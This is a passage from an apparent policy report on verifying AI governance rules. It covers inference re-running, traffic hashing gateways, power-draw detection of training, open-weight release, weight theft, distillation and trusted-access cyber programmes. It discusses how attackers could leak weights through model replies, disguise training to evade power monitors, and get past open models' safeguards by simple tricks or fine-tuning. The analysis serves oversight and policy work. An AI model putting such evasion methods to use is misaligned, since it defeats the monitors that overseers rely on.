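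Attackers who knew the seeds did better. The monitor caught all of them on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030. At 0.030 bits per token, an attacker who controlled all the servers of a service that writes a trillion tokens a day could leak the example model's 200 gigabytes in about 53 days. A password would leak within a few replies. The monitor might do better in practice. It had only 250 replies to work with, and the researchers had to make its allowance for honest mismatches generous because they set it from only 125 replies.

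A regulator can use the same comparison to check whether the declared model wrote a reply. Rinberg and colleagues cite a closely related test that almost always recognises a compressed copy of a model within 300 tokens. If a treaty required a country to share a particular model, its partners could use such a test to check whether they were getting the full version. The cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, still takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token on models the size of Llama 2.

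Both papers assume the log is complete, because they describe a company defending itself against an intruder. Under a treaty, the company or its government is the suspect. If it leaves some replies out of the log, re-running the others will not reveal the omission.

### Fingerprints of all the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes how to get a complete log from an untrusted Prover. The Prover and the Verifier install a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes all traffic in both directions and sends the Verifier only the hashes, while the Prover keeps the original data. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. The Prover must load the corresponding data into a separate secure facility, which checks that the data match the hashes and re-runs the computation.

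Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the fibre, so the Prover can read everything sent to the Verifier and recompute the hashes itself. The gateway also overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message and evens out the packets' timing.

The Verifier doesn't need to check many records. If a fraction f of the records is false and the Verifier checks k of them, then

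chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, no matter how much traffic there is. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day would send a billion replies of 1,000 tokens each, and checking the text of 3,200 of them takes less than half an hour on one H100.

The same formula shows why sampling can't enforce a rule on single uses. If one record in a thousand is false, a billion replies a day include a million with false records. If only one of the billion has a false record, 3,200 checks have about a 1 in 310,000 chance of including it.

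The Prover also has to store everything the gateway hashes. Chat services often send each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes, which is much larger than the token itself. For the trillion-token service, the wrappers alone would take up 200 terabytes a day, although they are repetitive and should compress well.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. A small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, according to the proposal. The proposal also assumes that guards watch the building to make sure it has no other connection. The gateway can't prevent someone from hiding information in the prompts that users send in. It also doesn't stop a secret job, but makes it hard to get the results out. A new 200-gigabyte model would be difficult to slip past it, but a single page of text would be much easier. If the company uses the results inside the same building, they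 never have to pass through the gateway, so the Verifier needs evidence of what the chips are doing.

### Telling training from inference by power

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow existing models to keep running on registered chips, but it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and have inspectors monitor medium-sized ones. Inspectors would therefore need to tell whether chips were training a model or only running one, preferably without looking at anyone's data.

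Training and inference use power differently. Inference only passes data forwards through the model. Training also runs a backward pass and then updates the weights. The update is limited by memory, so it draws less power than the steps around it. When thousands of chips train one model together, they also alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle.

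A regulator could look for these patterns in the chip's readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, in 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Their program learned from labelled examples to recognise training. A version trained on data from only one type of data-centre chip was still more than 90 per cent accurate on the others. A cloud company could use this now to check on customers, who control their own programs but not the machine that runs them. An outside inspector couldn't rely on the readings, because the owner of the machine controls the software that reports them.

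Inspectors could instead attach a sensor of their own. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The weight update was the clearest sign of training.

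*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe but trained its detector only on recordings of the declared work. The detector flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. The weak point is the reference recording of the declared work. If the operator gets training into that recording, the detector can miss hidden training and raise no alarm that would make inspectors suspicious.

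A single meter at a building's power input would be easier to install than a probe on every chip in a large cluster. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out how well such a meter could detect the once-a-second rhythm of training, and found that it would have to take at least two readings a second.

| Study | Data | Main result | On the hardest disguised training | False alarms |
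|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, nine types of chip | 98.2% of recordings sorted correctly | 43–87% recognised | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, one chip | 97% sorted correctly into training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% recognised, at least 98% with an extra rule for weight updates | No separate figure; 3% sorted wrongly overall |
| Kimpson | Current probe, one chip | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | All 188 hidden episodes found, typically within 3 seconds | One in 8.8 hours |
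| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole building | At least 96% of five-minute windows flagged | As few as 27% of windows flagged, but at least 87% of runs caught within a day | 1% of windows; 0.1% of day-long runs |

These rates work well for one chip but much less well for a data centre. If inspectors checked every chip in the trillion-token service once at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, they would have about 180 false alarms to follow up. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 660 an hour across the service. But a large training run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips trigger alarms together. The single meter avoids the problem, and adding up a day's evidence gives it far fewer false alarms than relying on any one window.

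Its weakness is that all of its data are simulated. Owners don't publish detailed power measurements of large facilities, and the researchers had to build their own model of how inference draws power. Kimpson ran real experiments, but on one chip and with an AI model of 168 million parameters.

Disguise also made the work less efficient. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguises that worked best against the meter took 1.9 to 3.7 times the normal compute to reach the same result. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Such losses might deter a company racing its competitors but not a government with a single secret project.

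Recognising the type of work is easier than measuring its amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how much hidden work a machine could do if only its total energy use were monitored. The amount is large because operations differ greatly in how much energy they take. From measurements on A100 chips, the predecessor of the H100, they put the upper limit at 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. In a test, they hid work equal to 0.41 times the declared capacity.

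The limit falls to 0.059 if the Verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions and the Prover accepts several other restrictions. If the same figure held for H100s, a Prover with a cluster of 10,000 could still hide 5 × 10²² FLOP a day, enough to pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days.

### Reinforcement learning looks like both

When a model writes its practice attempts during reinforcement learning, the chips do the same work as when the model answers customers. A sensor has no backward pass or weight update to detect until the developer trains the model on those attempts.

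How much of the work looks like inference depends on what share of the model's attempts the developer trains on. Writing a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, but writing uses the chips three to five times less efficiently. If the developer trains on every attempt, writing therefore accounts for 50 to 63 per cent of the chip time. If the developer trains on only the best tenth, writing accounts for more than 90 per cent.

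A five-second recording from such a run would often contain no weight update, because in reinforcement learning the updates may be minutes apart. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording in their collection included at least one complete update. A sensor that recorded continuously would still catch the updates, but only if it was on the right chips. Developers often generate the attempts on one group of chips and update the weights on another, so the first group never does anything that looks like training. None of the four studies in the table lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so their error rates may not hold for it, even though it now takes up a large share of developers' compute.

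Kimpson and colleagues' meter might also misclassify ordinary inference as training. They warn that inference can have a regular rhythm, for instance when a company runs a model over a large batch of documents or sets servers aside to read prompts.

The European Commission counts the compute for private practice attempts as part of a model's training, so an inspector who relied on sensors would misclassify much of it as inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that the line between training and inference will become less reliable as a basis for rules. It mentions one possible substitute, special hardware that would account for all of a chip's operations and so prove that certain ones did not take place, but this hardware is at an early stage of design.

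Traffic records could help in the meantime, because answers to customers leave the data centre while practice attempts mostly stay inside. If a data centre declares that it serves the public and its chips are busy all day, but few tokens cross the gateway, the operator would need to explain why. The reason may be innocent, such as safety tests or the company's own programming work, and the Verifier could check it by re-running a sample of that work.

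### A verified answer and its use

Suppose that two people ask the same service, in the same words, how to find weak points in a particular kind of office network, and get the same answer. One looks after such a network and the other wants to break into it. The Verifier re-runs both replies and confirms that the approved model wrote them with its filters on. The hashes match, and the sensors correctly detect inference. None of these checks tells the Verifier that one of the two people plans a break-in.

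The methods in this section identify computations, but not what people do with the output, which may happen weeks later and far from any data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves it to the secure facility to decide even the narrower question of whether the declared work complies with the rules. That facility can apply any test that a computer can run on a prompt and a reply, but it can't test the intentions of the person who typed the prompt.

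| Rule | What could show a breach | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the public only models that have passed risk tests | Re-running replies picked at random from the traffic | Private copies; undeclared data centres |
| Keep filters switched on | Running the declared filter on a sample of prompts | Harmful requests that the filter lets through |
| Give treaty partners a particular model | Comparing replies to the partners with the reference model's | A better model that the country keeps to itself |
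| Use registered chips only for inference | Power sensors and traffic records | Small training jobs; much of reinforcement learning |
| Do not use a model to plan attacks | None of these methods | What each answer was for |

A developer that knows its customers can check compliance with the last rule somewhat better, because it can infer more about someone's purpose from a long series of requests from one account than from a single prompt. Nobody has such a record when a person runs a downloaded model at home.

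### The privacy objection

Monitoring training mostly intrudes on companies, but monitoring inference involves people's conversations, which may include medical questions, legal problems and unpublished work. Ansari writes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring each training run doesn't, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

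The Verifier doesn't have to read users' conversations. Under the gateway proposal, it receives only hashes. The conversations stay with the company that already has them, except for the few the Verifier selects, which go to a facility that re-runs them without showing them to the Verifier. With 3,200 checks a day, any one reply in the trillion-token service has about a 1 in 310,000 chance of being selected.

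This seems a good answer to the fear that inspectors will read people's conversations, but a less convincing one to the fear that somebody else will. Hashes are useless as evidence unless the Prover can produce the original data, so the company has to keep every conversation for as long as the agreement requires, including those it would otherwise have deleted. Hackers, courts and the company's own government might all want access to that archive. A short retention period would reduce the danger but leave the Verifier less time to follow up a suspicion.

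Supporters of sensors can reply that the sensors don't collect conversations. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as content-agnostic, since power and temperature measured once a second reveal nothing about what the user typed. That is less certain for faster sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to reconstruct a user's text from some types of model. But their own detector lost little accuracy when they made its readings 256 times less frequent, so inspectors may be able to choose sensors too slow to recover text.

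Baker and colleagues propose a different protection, monitoring only operations that use thousands of chips for months. They worry that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever runs it. Their limit keeps inspectors away from personal computers and small businesses, but it does not protect the millions of people whose conversations pass through a large service.

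All these protections suit rules on mass deployment, because a small random sample is enough to catch a service that breaks such a rule a million times a day. To catch a single burglar who used the service, a government would have to examine the text of every conversation.

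## Rules on releasing, copying and distilling models

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can at least check users' conversations for signs that someone is copying the model, and close the account. If the model proves more dangerous than expected, the company can add a filter or withdraw it. Nearly every workable rule on small-scale fine-tuning or inference depends on a company in this position. Once anyone can download the weights, no company controls every copy, so a government has no one it can order to take these steps.

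As a middle ground, a developer may share its weights with a few cloud companies, each of which can also keep records and refuse customers. But each company is one more place from which the weights can leak. If ten companies hold the weights and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent.

A model's developer may publish its weights, or someone may steal them. A rival can also copy much of what the model does, without having the weights, by training another model on its answers.

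### Publishing the weights

A ban on publishing a model's weights is easy to write, and a breach is easy to see. A government that licenses large training runs could require developers to promise not to publish the weights, just as Shavit would attach terms on security and later use. The government would know which developer had broken the promise, so the threat of a large fine should deter most companies.

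No penalty can reverse the release, though. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, says the developer can no longer detect misuse, improve the safeguards when people find flaws in them, choose who has access, or withdraw the model. A court can order one website to take the file down, but it can't find the copies held elsewhere.

The ban also reaches only developers who need a licence. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and several took less compute than the existing legal triggers. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, 4.9 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2. A publication rule tied to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would have missed all three. On Epoch AI's index of ability, Kimi K2.5 scores 148, just behind GPT-5 at 150, which by a speculative estimate took eleven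 times as much compute. (The figure for Kimi K2.5 is double the rough estimate used earlier to size Cursor's training, so Cursor may have used twice as much too.)

Once a model is released, governments have trouble even finding out who uses it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). This makes models harder to trace than the Chinese telephone equipment that Congress once had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks, because inspectors can find physical equipment such as a radio on a mast.

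A model's developer may know little about who uses it, as the companies' answers to the committees show. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each, and estimates that replacing one of the models could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one, so sales figures would not show this use. The committees learned of it by asking the companies directly, a method that works with well-known companies that employ lawyers.

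*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and that they warn removing the models later would take years. Such a rule applies to the buyer, who is much easier to find than everyone with a copy, but it depends on the buyer knowing which model is inside a product.

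### The case for open release

Much of what users want from open-weight models comes from the same loss of developer control that worries regulators. AISI points out that people can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and can adapt it to their own work. The developer can't change or discontinue the model. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's teams, is possible only with the weights.

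Price is another reason. AISI ran models through its simulated network attack, allowing each run 100 million tokens. A run cost about $85 at the developers' advertised prices with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two open models didn't perform equally well, but that may not matter to a company with a simpler job. Cheap models also help small firms compete. Nearly 200 American startups have urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

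Models that users can download also make them less dependent on a few companies and the governments that regulate those companies. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that the United States temporarily used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign hospital that relied on such a model could suddenly lose access to it, but would still have any model it had downloaded.

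The House chairs make nearly the opposite argument, that cheap Chinese models create a dependence Beijing can exploit later. They mention new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate terms, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. This is a fair worry about future versions, but it's less convincing about models Airbnb already has on its own servers, since nobody can take those back.

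Open models can also help with defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the research organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated, because criminals can change their tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

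These benefits mostly come from models that aren't very dangerous, and Shavit also thinks that developers should release many models openly. The loss of enforcement matters mainly for the few models that could do serious harm, which suggests testing each model before release instead of treating all open models alike. American policy doesn't yet work that way. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but leave out open ones. Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the bill works, it will increase the number of capable models that nobody can recall after release.

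### Theft and leaks

The example model's 200-gigabyte file takes 27 minutes to copy over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. Because the original stays in place, a developer may learn of the theft months later or never. Shavit's scheme does not cover the copying of weights.

An inspector can check whether the developer has taken precautions, but not whether they have worked.

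| Security duty | How an outsider could check it | What the check can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can read the weights | Access lists, logs and interviews | Whether someone with permission made a copy |
| Limit how much data can leave the servers | Try to send out a dummy file of the same size | Slow leaks; copies on a portable drive |
| Delete unneeded copies | Search the declared storage | Copies somewhere else |
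| Report thefts | Compare the reports with what police or intelligence agencies know | Thefts that nobody has noticed |

An audit also shows only what was in place on the day of the visit. Illinois will require one audit a year, and between audits someone could take the example model by switching off the limit on outgoing data for half an hour. Automatic checks can run all the time. For example, re-running a sample of the model's replies slows anyone trying to smuggle the weights out through them, but it doesn't cover other ways of taking the weights.

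Stealing a model doesn't have the same consequences as releasing it. A spy agency that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, so most people still have to use the developer's service, where the developer can enforce its rules. The agency can use its copy however it likes. If a thief sells access to the model, the developer may recognise it, as Moonshot AI's employees recognised their own model in Cursor's product. But a thief can also publish the file, which results in an open release that no licence condition could have prevented.

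### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can distill a strong model without breaking into anyone's systems. It sends many questions to that model (the teacher), keeps the good answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an account of a Reuters investigation. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, training on them once takes 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, computation equal to less than seven hours on one H100.

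Even larger distillation runs use much less compute than pretraining. Training the example model on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.5% of its pretraining compute. The student usually has to be a capable model already, and Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips. So the Verifier may well have a record of the student's pretraining, but it will underestimate the distilled model's capabilities because the record leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

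Pistillo and Villalobos tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. Another model used a fiftieth of the compute. They recommend that regulators allow for a reduction of up to a factor of ten, which would in effect lower a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ for a distilled model. The factor of ten is a rough estimate because it is based partly on how much smaller student models are than their teachers, and a smaller student may also perform worse.

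They also propose applying the full duties to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. This works well when a developer trains a large model, never releases it, and sells a small distilled version that falls below the threshold. The teacher's training is a large run in the developer's own data centre, where inspectors can find it. But when the teacher belongs to a competitor, its training was another company's lawful run, and inspectors have to work out where the student's data came from.

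A training transcript is poor evidence of distillation because it contains the training text, but nothing in that text identifies the author. If the student's developer falsely claims that its own model wrote the answers, the Verifier can detect this by re-running a sample. But the developer could instead say that contractors wrote them or that they came from the internet, which now contains a good deal of AI-generated text.

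The teacher's developer has better evidence, because the questions came through accounts on its service. But if that service generates a trillion tokens a day, 10 billion tokens spread over 100 days would be a ten-thousandth of its output. Divided among thousands of accounts, they would look much like ordinary heavy use.

### The accusation of September 2026

The US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies have taken billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's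 knowledge.

The agencies generally accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to how these companies obtained the answers. By their account, the companies used resellers known as transfer stations, which hide the customer's identity and get around the American firms' ban on users in China. They say the companies also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

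China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. This response mostly disputes that the companies did anything wrong, with less emphasis on denying that they did what they were accused of. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials made similar arguments in private talks in July and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no commitments.

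Chen and Li also complain that the agencies gave no evidence. Some of the details the agencies did give can't be right as written. They state that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and got the period wrong. Their list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download, so using it needed no evasion.

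Reuters provides the best outside evidence that Chinese developers train on the answers of American models. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. The review doesn't establish how much the developers gained. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

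If distillation is the main cause, American companies could widen the gap by guarding their own services, without any inspection in China. If it is one cause among several, better guarding would slow the followers somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic already forbid unauthorised training of competing models on their outputs, but these terms only give them grounds to close an account or sue. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, to share what they find with each other, and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Altering answers could also affect honest customers who ask a lot of questions, giving them worse answers.

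### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the gap depend on what the tester measures. Epoch AI compares models on many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index limited to cybersecurity. Anthropic's researchers tested whether Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, as their Claude Mythos Preview could in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has similarly strong abilities. The newest result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

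| Source | What it compares | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best at each date since January | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | Building complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
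| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4, or 5 until the weights came out |

AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for most of 2025, so the gap has since narrowed. The House chairs go further and write that one can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas. They cite an American developer's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which matches the one Fasano and colleagues published. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells closed models, and Barry put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind. But AISI has no such interest, and its latest estimate is at the shorter end.

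Benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform compared with closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores, particularly when one user keeps bringing new kinds of problems. But an attacker who repeats the same attack on a thousand targets may not need that robustness.

The strongest open models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which fills the memory of 70 H100s. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they still need 18 H100s, which would have cost around $560,000 in 2025. That is slightly more than the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unregistered. But the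 treaty measures chips by speed and not memory, so twelve H200s, which are about as fast as H100s and have 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the compressed model without being registered.

Most people who want such a model will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which can keep records and refuse customers much as the developer of a closed model can. This gives a regulator some control over the largest open models, but less than over closed ones, because a customer refused by one host can go to another, or rent bare machines and load the weights there. This control also fades as models small enough to run on a gaming card catch up.

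### Whether the lag gives time to prepare

Baker and colleagues value monitoring training partly because it gives governments time to build defences. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Events in the spring and summer of 2026 offer a rough test of this idea.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The defenders had about four months before GLM-5.3 came out in August. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anyone with the weights could also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which the House chairs say would cost a few thousand dollars.

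Finding a flaw is only the start, however. Somebody has to write a fix, and users have to install it:

time to spare = lag − time to find the flaw − time to fix it − time until users install the fix

Suppose the lag is five months, defenders need two months to find a flaw, and the fix takes another month. A browser that updates itself within a week is safe with weeks to spare. A hospital that updates its equipment every six months may be exposed for up to four months.

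Publishing a security fix can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks only required a user to load a web page. Mozilla can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, but makers of software that people update by hand have less room to do so. A defender who publishes thousands of fixes in a hurry also gives attackers a clue to each flaw.

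Attackers are already using open models rather than waiting for better ones. The House chairs cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case doesn't show how much the model contributed to the break-ins.

The lag seems to give useful time to large software companies that have early access to the closed model and can update their users quickly. It gives much less useful time to everyone who depends on slow updates. Defenders also have to start again with each new generation of models, because a better model finds flaws that the last one missed.

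This evidence comes from software, where defenders can fix the flaws. AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber tests to other abilities, and four to seven months would be very little time to prepare for a new biological threat. Even in software, defenders get a head start only if they receive the closed model before everyone else has an equally capable one, so someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

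## Trusted access run by model developers

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview and let them use the model without giving them the weights. This arrangement is usually called trusted access. A developer offers a model, or some of its abilities, only to users it has vetted, and withdraws access from anyone who breaks its conditions. This is attractive to a regulator because a company it can inspect and fine controls access to a dangerous model.

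Ordinary terms of service also set conditions, but anyone can accept them with a click, and the company acts only if it later notices a breach. A staged release keeps a model from most people for a while and then gives it to everyone, whereas trusted access can stay in place for as long as the danger lasts.

Identity checks by cloud companies establish who is renting the chips, whatever model the customer runs on them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such checks could lead investigators to the customer behind a large training run, but they do little about someone who rents two servers to run downloaded weights.

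### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone about to repair the code or attack it. Filters that block every such request hinder defenders, so OpenAI relaxed them for people whose identity it had checked. Individuals went through an automated check, and a few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation.

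By 14 April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also added higher tiers with stricter checks. Members of the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Anthropic was far more selective at the time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview.

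OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the tiers with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user who wants to check that a fix works asks for a program that exploits the flaw. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer, such as a scanner for unpatched versions. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. If the user then asks for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even for the vetted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, builds the attack and tries it on a test server.

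That last request names a website but includes no proof that the user has permission to attack it, so OpenAI has to rely on what it learned when it approved the user, the limits it set on the approved work, and monitoring for misuse. It also has to be sure that the approved user is the one typing. Since 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models have had to turn on stronger account security, because anyone who stole their password would get the same access.

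OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more willing to help with cybersecurity requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. An inspector with a complete record of GPT-5.5's pretraining therefore couldn't tell which customers can get the model to write an exploit. That depends on later training, filters around the model and a list of approved accounts.

### Anthropic's programmes

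In May 2025, before Mythos, Anthropic was exempting some users from the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons. It first checked by hand that each organisation was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and kept information secure.

Project Glasswing, the programme for Mythos Preview, began in April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on a single partner could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people.

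On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for the public, passed risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are also a single model.

Hand-picking partners could not continue for long if, as Anthropic expects, hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened applications for Mythos-class models on 6 October, in three tiers. This is how they stood at the start of December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

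| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join | Security the member must have | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals, with no default limit on users | Multi-factor login; access keys that expire within seven days | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks; writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Login that resists phishing; company-controlled devices; limits on outgoing traffic; background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
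| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users each | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The lowest tier is much easier to enter than Glasswing was. A freelance researcher with a paid account, a passport and a phone camera can apply and expect an answer in about two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show that it does this work, for example through an industry accreditation. A small firm without accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report, contract or client reference.

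Anthropic seems to take organisations' word on background checks and most of the other security measures, since it asks them for an attestation. Its software enforces a few of the rules. For instance, if an organisation that manages its access through Anthropic's developer console exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose their privileges until it is back under the limit.

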